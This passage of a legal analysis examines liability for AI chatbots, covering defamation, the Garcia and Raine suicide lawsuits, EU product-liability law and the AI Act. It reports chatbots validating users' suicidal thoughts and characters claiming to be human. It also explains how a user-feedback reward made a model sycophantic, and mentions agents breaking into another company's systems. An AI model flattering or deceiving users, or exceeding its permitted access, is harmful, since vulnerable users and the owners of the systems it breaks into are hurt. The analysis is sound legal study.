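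The broader view would also require a broader block. A model can word the same accusation in many ways, so a filter that looks for one sentence will miss most of them. The simplest reliable block is to refuse every question about the person, which also withholds true information. Sending a complaint also takes little effort. A politician with a real conviction could deny it, and a cautious company might find it easier to refuse questions about the politician than to investigate.

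German law limits this risk for ordinary search engines by requiring them to act only on obvious violations. The Munich court thought Google might reasonably wait for a complaint before checking an AI Overview, but it refused to limit the duty to obvious cases, because Google could compare the overview with its sources. That reasoning works for a tool that retrieves web pages, but a chatbot that answers from its weights has no list of sources to check against, so its developer would have to investigate the facts.

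Blocking also requires control over the output. Adams used "Google AI" as a single label for several tools, including the open-weight Gemma models. Google cannot filter the answers from a copy of Gemma that someone else runs.

Notifying an AI company of false statements has already had practical effects. Starbuck repeatedly told Meta that its AI was falsely linking him to the Capitol riot, then sued the company and settled in August 2025. Meta reportedly agreed to hire him as a consultant on political bias. The other terms are secret, so the settlement is not evidence that a court would have accepted his argument.

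### Libel as defective design

The other proposal is to treat a libel as the result of a badly designed product. Dickinson, again following Volokh, argues that existing law can do this because defamation has never required a human author. He cites a 1983 Georgia case in which a telephone company faced liability for a phone book advertisement that misprinted a transmission repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". Liability did not require anyone to intend the insult, and an error in the design of a machine can be as culpable as an error in typesetting.

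On this reading, the claimant must show that a better design was available, as product liability law also requires. A general objection that models invent things will not be enough, as it was not in Walters, and some errors may survive any training method, so the claim has to be about a particular design choice. For example, ChatGPT told Riehl that it could not open the legal complaint but later summarised it anyway. A claimant could argue that OpenAI should have trained ChatGPT to stop once it had said it could not open the document, or added a check to make it stop. An expert could test either change without finding where in the weights the accusation came from.

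OpenAI could answer that such a change would also block useful answers, for example when a user pastes in part of a document that the model cannot open. A court would then have to weigh the reduction in false accusations against the increase in refusals, and it would need measurements of both. A claim about one output therefore raises questions about training, testing and filters, although the claimant still does not have to show that anything was wrong with the data.

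The design reading mainly helps private people, because a careless design is negligence and public figures have to prove actual malice. Even private people may have to prove actual malice if the statement concerns a matter of public interest and they want damages without proving a loss.

A pending case against Google could test the idea on stronger facts than those in Walters. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, alleges that an AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued it for deceptive practices, and that the sources cited did not support the claim. Customers cancelled contracts, and the company estimates its losses at $110 million to $210 million. In January 2026 a federal court sent the case back to Minnesota state court. If that court treats Wolf River as a private figure, the company could win by proving negligence, which would require evidence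 of what Google should have done differently.

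## Chatbots as defective products: Garcia v. Character Technologies and Raine v. OpenAI

Plaintiffs in American AI libel suits usually end up arguing about how the developer designed its chatbot. When a chatbot's user dies, the family can make that argument from the start, because product liability holds manufacturers responsible for injuries caused by defects in their products. The injury comes through the chatbot's words, but the alleged fault is in how the company trained the model and built the app around it.

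The main ruling so far came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida. A California couple filed *Raine v. OpenAI* three months later, and it is now one of dozens of similar suits against the company.

### What makes a product defective

*Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the blueprint, such as a crack in one bottle that makes it explode. A design defect is a danger in the blueprint itself. Failure to warn means the manufacturer did not tell people about a risk that was not obvious. Chatbot suits mostly concern design and warnings, because the company supplies the same model to everyone.

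Most American courts judge a design by a risk-utility test, which asks whether its benefits outweigh its dangers. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential 1998 summary of the law, also requires the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk and kept the benefits. Sharkey notes that few courts have adopted this requirement in full, but a claimant who can't name a better design will find it hard to show that the existing one was unreasonable.

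The comparison can be written as an inequality. An alternative design is worth adopting if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C + U

where p₀ is the chance of an injury under the existing design, p₁ is the chance under the alternative, L is the size of the loss, C is the extra cost to the company, and U is the benefit that users would lose. Courts rarely have figures for all of these, and juries weigh them roughly.

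Lawyers call this strict liability, but a test of whether the design was reasonable is close to negligence. The law is more favorable to claimants in California, where most of the suits against OpenAI are pending. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant there can win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, once the claimant proves that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

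All this applies only to products. Courts have generally exempted services, such as a doctor's advice, and have been reluctant to treat ideas as products. In one case that Sharkey discusses, readers of a mushroom guide became severely ill after eating mushrooms they had picked, and a federal appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product. Yet courts have treated aeronautical charts as products. Sharkey would ask instead whether a company mass-produces something that could injure many people. By that test, ChatGPT looks like a product, while a system fine-tuned for a single law firm looks more like a service.

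### Garcia: the app and the ideas expressed in it

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character A.I., an app on which people talk to chatbots that play characters. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. She alleged that he had become addicted to the app and fallen in love with one of its characters, and that his mental health had declined over the following months.

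In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida took Garcia's allegations as true to decide whether to dismiss the case. Some of the allegations concerned training. The company's founders had worked at Google on LaMDA, a language model trained on human dialogue and stories, and Garcia alleged that the model behind Character A.I. began at Google. Users could create their own characters, but these relied mainly on the company's programming and training data. She also alleged that the company used her son's conversations to hold his attention and so collect more data for its models.

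Other allegations concerned how the app presented itself. Characters wrote "Uhm", displayed the dots that signal someone typing, and often insisted they were real people. The app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024.

The defendants argued that Character A.I. was a service. Conway held that it was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not to the extent that they arose from ideas the app expressed. The sexual content of some conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide fell into the second category. The alleged design defects she listed included the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems, users' inability to exclude indecent material, and the characters' human mannerisms. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects.

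Conway borrowed this distinction from cases about other apps. In one, a pedestrian hit by a Lyft driver sued the company, claiming that its app distracted drivers. A Florida court treated the app as a product because the complaint was about how it worked.

Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* calls the distinction illusory, since nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. This is a good objection to the complaint about mannerisms, because a character's claim to be human is both a design choice and a sentence the model produces. The objection is weaker for age checks, which a company could add without changing the text of any conversation.

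Three of the four design complaints Conway listed could be fixed without retraining the model, so she did not have to decide whether a poor choice of training data can be a design defect. Her reasoning does not rule out that possibility.

Garcia's negligence claim also survived. Florida law normally makes a person liable for someone else's suicide only if they had custody or control of that person, and Garcia conceded that the defendants had neither. Conway relied on a more general rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it has a duty to take care. The failure-to-warn claim survived because Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers. She would still have had to prove that a warning would have reached her. Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

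### Why Google stayed in the case

Google objected that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Conway let Garcia pursue it on two grounds.

The first was that Google had supplied a component. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if the component is defective and causes the injury, or if the maker takes a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the integration creates the defect. Conway held that Google would not be liable merely because Character Technologies used technology similar to what Google had published. But Garcia also alleged that Google contributed the original model and supplied computing services without which the app could not have existed.

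The second was that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help in committing it. Garcia alleged that Google had refused to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and that its employees had warned that people might read too much into a model's words. Conway thought these allegations could support an inference that Google knew the later product was defective. She also noted that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies, unlike a social network that offers everyone the same service.

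Goldman points out that evidence about later changes to the model could have undermined the inference about knowledge. He also worries that the component ruling would make anyone who licenses a model liable for whatever a customer builds with it, and that developers would stop licensing as a result. Conway's reasoning is narrower, because it depended on Google's alleged part in building this app. Sharkey sees component liability as useful, since the supplier of a model may be in the best position to make it safe. An open-weight developer would be a harder case, because it supplies the component but may never have heard of the firm that builds a product on it.

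### The free speech defence

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because users have a right to receive the characters' output. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller assert the rights of young men whom a state had barred from buying beer. But the company also had to show that the output was speech.

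Character Technologies compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Judge Conway replied that the company had not explained how the two were alike. She drew on a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves decisions to an AI tool. Conway concluded that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage".

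The ruling left open whether the outputs are protected speech, but Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement by Garcia's lawyers, presented it as a finding that the outputs are not protected.

Goldman thinks words are plainly speech, and that the only sensible question is who is speaking. He adds that companies have their own right to publish, and that designing an app is part of their expression. The free speech organisation FIRE argues in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that without First Amendment protection, the government could control almost anything an AI system tells people, and claimants could use lawsuits to make developers remove ideas the claimants dislike. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) warns that denying protection would deter development.

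According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, Garcia had replied that the First Amendment protects expressions of human will, and that a chatbot predicts words without understanding them. This reply is incomplete because readers can have an interest in a text regardless of who or what produced it. For example, banning chatbots from criticising the government would harm readers even if no human had written the criticism.

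A better reply is to accept that the output is speech but argue that the company can still be liable for it. Defamation law imposes liability for speech, with fault requirements that protect speakers. A court could also ask whether the proposed safety measure singles out an idea. Requiring a company to test whether its model flatters people does not single out an idea, but requiring it to block every discussion of suicide comes much closer. The free speech defence may therefore be strong against some design claims and weak against others in the same lawsuit.

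No appeal court reviewed Conway's ruling. She refused permission for an early appeal, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). *When Chatbots Talk*, in the newsletter midwesterncitizen, says the case has reportedly settled, along with similar suits in Florida, New York, Colorado and Texas. Garcia never had to prove that the app was defective or that it caused the death.

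### Raine v. OpenAI: rules that changed

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it about his distress. He died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by his parents' lawyers, Edelson PC, alleges that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts and drew him away from his family. OpenAI disputes the complaint's claims.

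The Raines blame features of GPT-4o, the model their son used: a lasting memory of personal details, a humanlike manner, a tendency to keep conversations going, and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). They also allege that OpenAI cut short its safety testing and twice relaxed its instructions on conversations about self-harm.

| Date | What the Raines allege |
|---|---|
| 2022 | ChatGPT refused outright to answer questions about self-harm |
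| 8 May 2024 | OpenAI told the model to let users "feel heard", stay in the conversation, and not encourage or enable self-harm |
| 12 February 2025 | OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations" |

Instructions are useful evidence because a jury can read them, unlike a model's weights. If the Raines are right about OpenAI's 2022 rule, they can also point to it as an alternative design that the company had already used. OpenAI could answer that a flat refusal may leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to, so a jury would have to decide which rule was safer.

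The complaint also alleges that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day to more than 300 after the February change. The timing alone can't show that the change caused the increase, because a teenager whose condition was getting worse might have used the chatbot more anyway.

*OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that in November 2025 OpenAI blamed the death on Adam's misuse of ChatGPT. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, told Bloomberg's Metz that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

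Misuse is a weak defence when the company could foresee it. Sharkey cites a Supreme Court case about equipment makers whose customers later added asbestos parts. The Court held that a manufacturer could owe workers a warning about a danger someone else had introduced. OpenAI would struggle to argue that it did not foresee distressed users, because it had written instructions for talking to them. Causation may be a better defence, since the family has to show that a different design would probably have prevented the death.

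### How a training signal can make a model sycophantic

The National Law Review article suggests that alternative designs may be hard to identify for language models, because nobody can trace a particular answer to a particular piece of programming. An episode at OpenAI in April 2025 shows one way to avoid this problem. The company described it the following month in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

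During post-training, OpenAI scores the model's responses and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. How much each signal counts helps determine how the finished model behaves.

For an update on 25 April, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

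As a hypothetical example of how this can happen, suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback gives the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Weight on user feedback | Frank answer's total | Flattering answer's total | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 | Frank |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 | Frank |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 | Flattering |

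The model starts to favor flattery when user feedback counts for more than a third of the total, even though nobody has told it to flatter anyone and its pretraining documents have not changed.

OpenAI released the new version after its standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The company later called the release the wrong decision. The new model validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

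The episode shows that a developer can compare two versions of a model and replace the worse one without being able to explain either version's weights. A claimant could use the same method to propose an alternative design. However, the account does not prove the Raines' case. Adam died two weeks before the update, and Sewell Setzer had used another company's product more than a year earlier. OpenAI's assessment was also early, covered several changes made together, and did not report an experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs-up signal.

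### Three alternative designs compared

The Raines could argue that OpenAI should have used different training feedback, added a classifier to detect dangerous conversations, or kept minors off the service. The inequality balances differently for each alternative.

| Alternative design | Whom it could protect | Main cost to users | Hardest point to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback that rewards agreement less | Users of any age | Answers that some people like less | A less agreeable model would have changed the outcome |
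| Classifier on conversations | Users whose messages reveal the danger | Interruptions to harmless conversations | The interruption would have helped |
| Age limit | Minors | Teenagers lose the service and adults must prove their age | The check would have kept this user out |

Training on different feedback changes the model itself, so it affects every conversation, including those in which the user never mentions suicide. The developer would have to repeat some post-training but not pretraining, so C is fairly low. U might also be low, because people who prefer flattering answers are not necessarily better off with them. p₁ is difficult to estimate. An expert could measure how often each version validates a harmful belief in test conversations, but estimating the chance of a death from that rate requires evidence that may not exist.

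A classifier is a separate program that sorts messages or answers into categories, and the system can use the result to block an answer or show a helpline. The Raines allege that OpenAI already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They also say that OpenAI's systems tracked Adam's decline. If so, OpenAI would struggle to claim that detection was impossible or too expensive.

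False alarms are the main drawback. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 out of a million conversations involve serious danger, and that a classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 900 dangerous conversations and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in twelve would be right. If an alarm only displays a helpline number, a false one does little harm. If an alarm ends the conversation or calls the police, it could do considerable harm to novelists, nurses and grieving relatives, and to people in distress who lose a conversation they find helpful.

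Many of the people in these lawsuits were adults, whom an age limit would not protect. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five deaths among the first eight suits, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. A total ban on minors would also take a useful tool away from many students who come to no harm. Parental controls are less restrictive, and OpenAI introduced some after the Raines sued, but they help only if a parent knows about the account and sets them up.

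Goldman argues that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment does not let the government require them. The Supreme Court has since upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). The ruling weakens his argument, especially for an app that holds sexual conversations with children, but it does not settle the question for a general-purpose chatbot.

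On the facts the Raines allege, a classifier that triggers a mild response looks like the easiest alternative to defend, because OpenAI already had the technology and false alarms would have done users little harm. Different feedback might prevent more harm overall, but it would be harder to link to a single death. The argument for an age limit is stronger in Garcia's case than in the Raines', because Character A.I. offered romantic role-play while rated for ages 12 and over.

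### The suits that followed

In *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court combined *Raine* with 11 other suits against OpenAI. OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. The order also paused all 12 cases, including any challenge to the claimants' legal theories, until a judge took charge of the combined proceedings.

Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 coordinated suits before him by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The family of a 15-year-old in Lebanon filed one of them. The teenager died in April 2026, a year after Adam Raine.

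Rulings in related cases have concerned procedure or short-term protection. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to halt his estate's suit against OpenAI while a state case about his mother's death continued (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The same day, a San Francisco judge issued a temporary order requiring OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended after his former girlfriend said ChatGPT had fuelled his delusions about her (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026).

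People attacked by a chatbot user face a further difficulty in suing the chatbot's maker, because the user chose to commit the crime. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

States have taken a different approach. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, and cite sycophancy as evidence that it was trying to make people dependent on its product. A deception claim depends on what the company told the public and what it knew, so a state may be able to win without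 proving that a better design was available.

In the coordinated cases, the parties were still disputing in December whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it a "software-based service" in its filings. In litigation over teenagers' use of social media, a California court held that the platforms were not products but let the negligence claims continue. If Schulman follows that approach, the families could still sue for negligence, but they would lose *Barker*'s rule that the company must justify its design. A jury might also never hear about the changes OpenAI made after Adam Raine's death, because under *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a claimant in California can use a company's later safety improvements to support a strict liability claim but not to prove negligence.

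## The European Union's Product Liability Directive and AI

Families suing OpenAI in California are still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product. The EU has settled that question by legislation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for certain harms that their defective products cause, even if they took care, and its definition of a product includes software. It replaces a directive from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. (The original text had 9 December, which left products launched on that day under neither directive. The EU corrected it in May 2026.)

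### Software is a product, but information is not

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) explains the reasoning behind its rules in recitals, which precede the articles. According to one recital, software is a product whether it runs on the customer's device or on the provider's servers, and anyone who provides an AI system is a manufacturer. OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a "software-based service" would therefore not help the company in an EU court.

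The same recital excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is information too. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim over a newspaper's health column, whose author had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours rather than minutes. The court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

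A chatbot is different because it produces its advice by running, and according to the recital, software can cause damage "through its execution". The developer's argument is still somewhat persuasive against a claim about one false sentence, but much less so against a claim that the system behaves dangerously across many conversations. Judge Conway drew a similar distinction in Garcia's case between an app's design and the ideas it expressed.

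### How a court judges a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large may expect, given the product's design, intended users and foreseeable use. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children. The claimant does not have to identify a better design, though doing so would help her case. Releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

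Warnings protect a company less under the directive than they did in *Walters v. OpenAI*, because they cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A company also cannot use its terms of service to exclude liability to an injured person.

The court must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its release. A manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. This clearly covers a system that keeps retraining itself on its users' data. Most chatbots' weights stay fixed during a conversation, but a chatbot that stores memories of a user may treat that person differently after six months. A court could reasonably count this as learning too.

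None of these criteria depends on what data the developer used. A carefully trained model can still be defective, but careless training creates no liability under the directive unless the model is unsafe and injures someone. The directive therefore bases liability on what the model outputs, although evidence about training may help explain why the model was unsafe.

### Which harms count

The directive covers only three kinds of damage, and only people can claim for them, not companies:

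- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work

Psychological damage must affect the person's general state of health, so ordinary distress is not enough. A claimant who proves one of these harms can recover the resulting financial losses, such as therapy costs and lost wages. National law determines whether she can also recover for pain and suffering.

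The directive's list of compensable damage does not include damaged reputation or lost income from copyright. Lost copyright income looks like pure economic loss, which a recital excludes along with privacy infringements and discrimination. Even if copyright counts as property, someone who copies a novel leaves the author's right intact and reduces what it earns. These omissions fit the directive's purpose of protecting health and property, and people can still sue under defamation law, copyright law and other national rules. A harder case would be a man who develops medically diagnosed depression after a chatbot falsely calls him a criminal. The list includes his illness, but he would have to persuade the court that the system was unsafe and not merely inaccurate.

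### A case from January 2027

Suppose a company releases an advice chatbot in Germany in January 2027. A woman uses it every evening for months. It agrees with her growing belief that her colleagues are spying on her, and a psychiatrist eventually diagnoses a delusional disorder. She suspects that the company trained the model to agree with its users, as OpenAI did by accident in April 2025.

She has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Her medical records can establish the damage, but she needs evidence that the company holds to prove the defect and the causal link.

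To get evidence from the company, she must first present enough facts to make her claim plausible. Her diagnosis and the conversations might be enough, especially if an expert has tested the chatbot and found that it often endorses delusions. The court must then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees the documents. It can also require the company to present complex evidence in an understandable form, and the company may have to compile new documents.

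A court would probably refuse a request for the whole training set as disproportionate, and the claimant would learn little from billions of documents. She would do better to ask which reward signals the company used in post-training, how it tested for sycophancy, and what complaints it received. The company can also request evidence from her, such as evidence about her earlier medical history.

If the company fails to disclose what it should, the court must presume that the chatbot was defective. The same presumption applies if she shows that the chatbot breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, and a malfunction is much less obvious when a chatbot politely agrees with its user.

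Once a defect is established, the court must presume that it caused the harm if the harm is typical of that defect. Courts are to judge whether harm is typical mainly by looking at similar cases, of which there will be few in 2027.

Her best option is probably another presumption, which applies when proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity. She then has to show only that a defect, the causal link, or both are likely. The recitals list machine learning as a source of such complexity, and she would not have to explain how the AI system works.

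| Issue | What she must show | When the court must presume it |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | A medically recognised condition and the resulting losses | Never |
| Defect | The chatbot was less safe than the public is entitled to expect | The company withheld evidence, the chatbot broke a relevant safety rule or obviously malfunctioned, or proof is excessively difficult and a defect is likely |
| Causal link | The defect caused her condition | The condition is typical of an established defect, or proof is excessively difficult and the link is likely |
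| Faulty training | Nothing | Not needed |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that her symptoms began before she used the chatbot, but the burden on it could be heavy. The directive does not define "likely" as a percentage. Suppose the court thinks there is a 60% chance that the chatbot was defective and a 60% chance that such a defect would have caused her illness. The chance of both is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. If the court presumes both, the company pays for a harm that a defect probably did not cause. The justification is that the company understands its product much better than she does and can produce evidence to correct a mistaken presumption.

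Her case becomes much stronger if disclosure shows that the company knowingly rewarded flattery, but she can still win based on how the chatbot behaved even if the records show nothing wrong with the training.

### Updates and undiscoverable defects

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. A company has control for as long as it can supply updates, so a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers keeps control while it runs the chatbot. If an update in April 2027 made the chatbot more sycophantic, the company could not use the chatbot's safety in January as a defence.

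If an update or continued learning substantially changes a system, the system legally counts as a new product released on the date of the change. A chatbot released in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules after a large enough update.

The directive also excuses a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what the company knew, and it applies for as long as the company controls the product. OpenAI publicly described its sycophancy problem in May 2025, so a company would struggle to argue in 2027 that the same problem was undiscoverable.

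The development risk defence covers only defects that nobody could have discovered, so it does not cover known defects that nobody can fix, such as a model's tendency to invent facts. A developer would do better to argue that the public isn't entitled to expect a chatbot that never makes mistakes.

### Open-weight and modified models

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university group that publishes a model for research would normally qualify. But supplying software free of charge can still be commercial, for example if users provide personal data in exchange. A company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services would have difficulty claiming the exemption. Some open-weight models have licences that restrict their use, so they may not count as free and open-source software.

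If a business builds an exempt model into a product, the business, rather than the model's maker, is liable for the model's defects. If the model came from a commercial supplier, the injured person can generally claim the full amount from either the business or the supplier. This claim against the supplier is clearer than Megan Garcia's claim against Google. In Garcia's case, the judge relied on Google's alleged part in building the app.

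A firm that substantially modifies a model outside the original manufacturer's control, and then markets it, itself counts as a manufacturer. It can escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part it did not modify. This is harder to prove for a language model than for a refurbished machine, because fine-tuning can change weights throughout the model. The firm might have to test both versions to show that the original behaves just as badly.

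### Which countries are ready

A directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished. Twelve others had drafted laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress.

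Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed a law on 8 October (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026), while Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. The German law expressly covers apps, cloud services and AI systems (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Sweden is late, with a proposed start date of 1 January 2027 (Riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026).

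These delays affect claimants because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. In a country that had missed the deadline, the woman with the chatbot would have to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows.

National laws may also differ. The directive lets states exclude the defence for undiscoverable defects, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will do so. Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties" for presuming a defect or causation. The lower threshold may be unlawful, because the directive generally forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own.

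### The AI Act's duties on training data

The AI Act regulates training data directly, but it relies on regulators for enforcement and gives an injured person no right to damages.

The AI Act's data governance duty applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety functions in regulated products. The provider must use data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. It must also record where the data came from and examine it for harmful biases. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it in amendments that received final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). It now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products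 already covered by EU safety law.

A general advice chatbot is probably not high-risk, but one sold to treat depression could be, as a medical device. If its provider had trained it on unrepresentative data, a claimant could argue that the breach created a presumption under the Product Liability Directive that the chatbot was defective. This is the clearest way a fault in the training data could help a claim about what a system did, though the claimant would still need to establish causation.

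The second duty requires providers of general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. It has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has had power to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. The summary identifies major datasets and the most heavily used websites, but not each work. It is more useful to a copyright owner than to the woman in the invented case, because it does not have to include how much the company rewarded answers that users liked. A missing summary would also be unlikely to create a presumption of defect, since the duty is not meant to prevent injuries.

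### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed a second liability law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The directive would have let a court presume fault if a defendant refused to disclose evidence. If the claimant proved fault, the court could also have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's output, provided this was reasonably likely. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the harm. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) describes the proposal somewhat more broadly, as creating a presumption of fault for a broad range of damage.

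Under the proposal, training a high-risk system on data that did not meet the AI Act's quality criteria would have counted as a fault. This would have linked bad training data to a harmful output more directly than any current EU rule does. The proposal would also have helped people with claims that the Product Liability Directive excludes, such as discrimination.

Some members of the European Parliament want to revive the proposal. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialists and Greens called for a new law in October 2026, while the centre-right politician Arba Kokalari answered that the AI Act was enough. Regulators can punish a provider under the AI Act, but the Act does not compensate a rejected job applicant, so her answer leaves out the people the proposal was meant to help.

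A newer argument for legislation is that AI agents have caused harm before their commercial release. Jahangir (2026) writes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that such incidents have intensified the debate over responsibility for testing. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The Product Liability Directive offers little help in such a case, because a company cannot claim under it and a developer may be able to show that a system still in testing had neither reached the market nor entered service.

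### The AI LEAD Act in the United States

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. Like the EU's directive, their bill would classify AI systems as products. It would let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs, inadequate warnings and broken express warranties. A company that deploys someone else's system could also be liable if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it.

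The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Congress has not enacted it. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

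## Dual-use capability: tools with lawful and unlawful uses

Product liability concerns tools that are less safe than they should be. But a tool that works as its maker intended can still do harm if someone uses it to break the law. A dual-use capability is one that serves both lawful and harmful ends. For example, a model that can find flaws in a hospital's software is useful to both the hospital's engineers and a thief.

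American copyright law has long had a rule on when the maker of a dual-use tool is liable for its users' infringement. In March 2026 the Supreme Court made that rule more favourable to makers.

### From the video recorder to the internet provider

Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, a home video recorder. They argued that viewers were copying the studios' programmes and that Sony had supplied the equipment to do it. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, Americans had bought about 10 million video recorders.

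In *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that Sony was not liable for copyright infringement by buyers of its Betamax video recorder. Justice Stevens borrowed a rule that patent law applies to ordinary goods with many uses. A company may sell copying equipment without being liable for its buyers' infringements if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Betamax met this test because some copyright owners were happy for viewers to record their programmes, and because recording a programme to watch it later was fair use even if the owner objected. The word "capable" makes the test easy to pass, because a maker does not have to show that most buyers obey the law.

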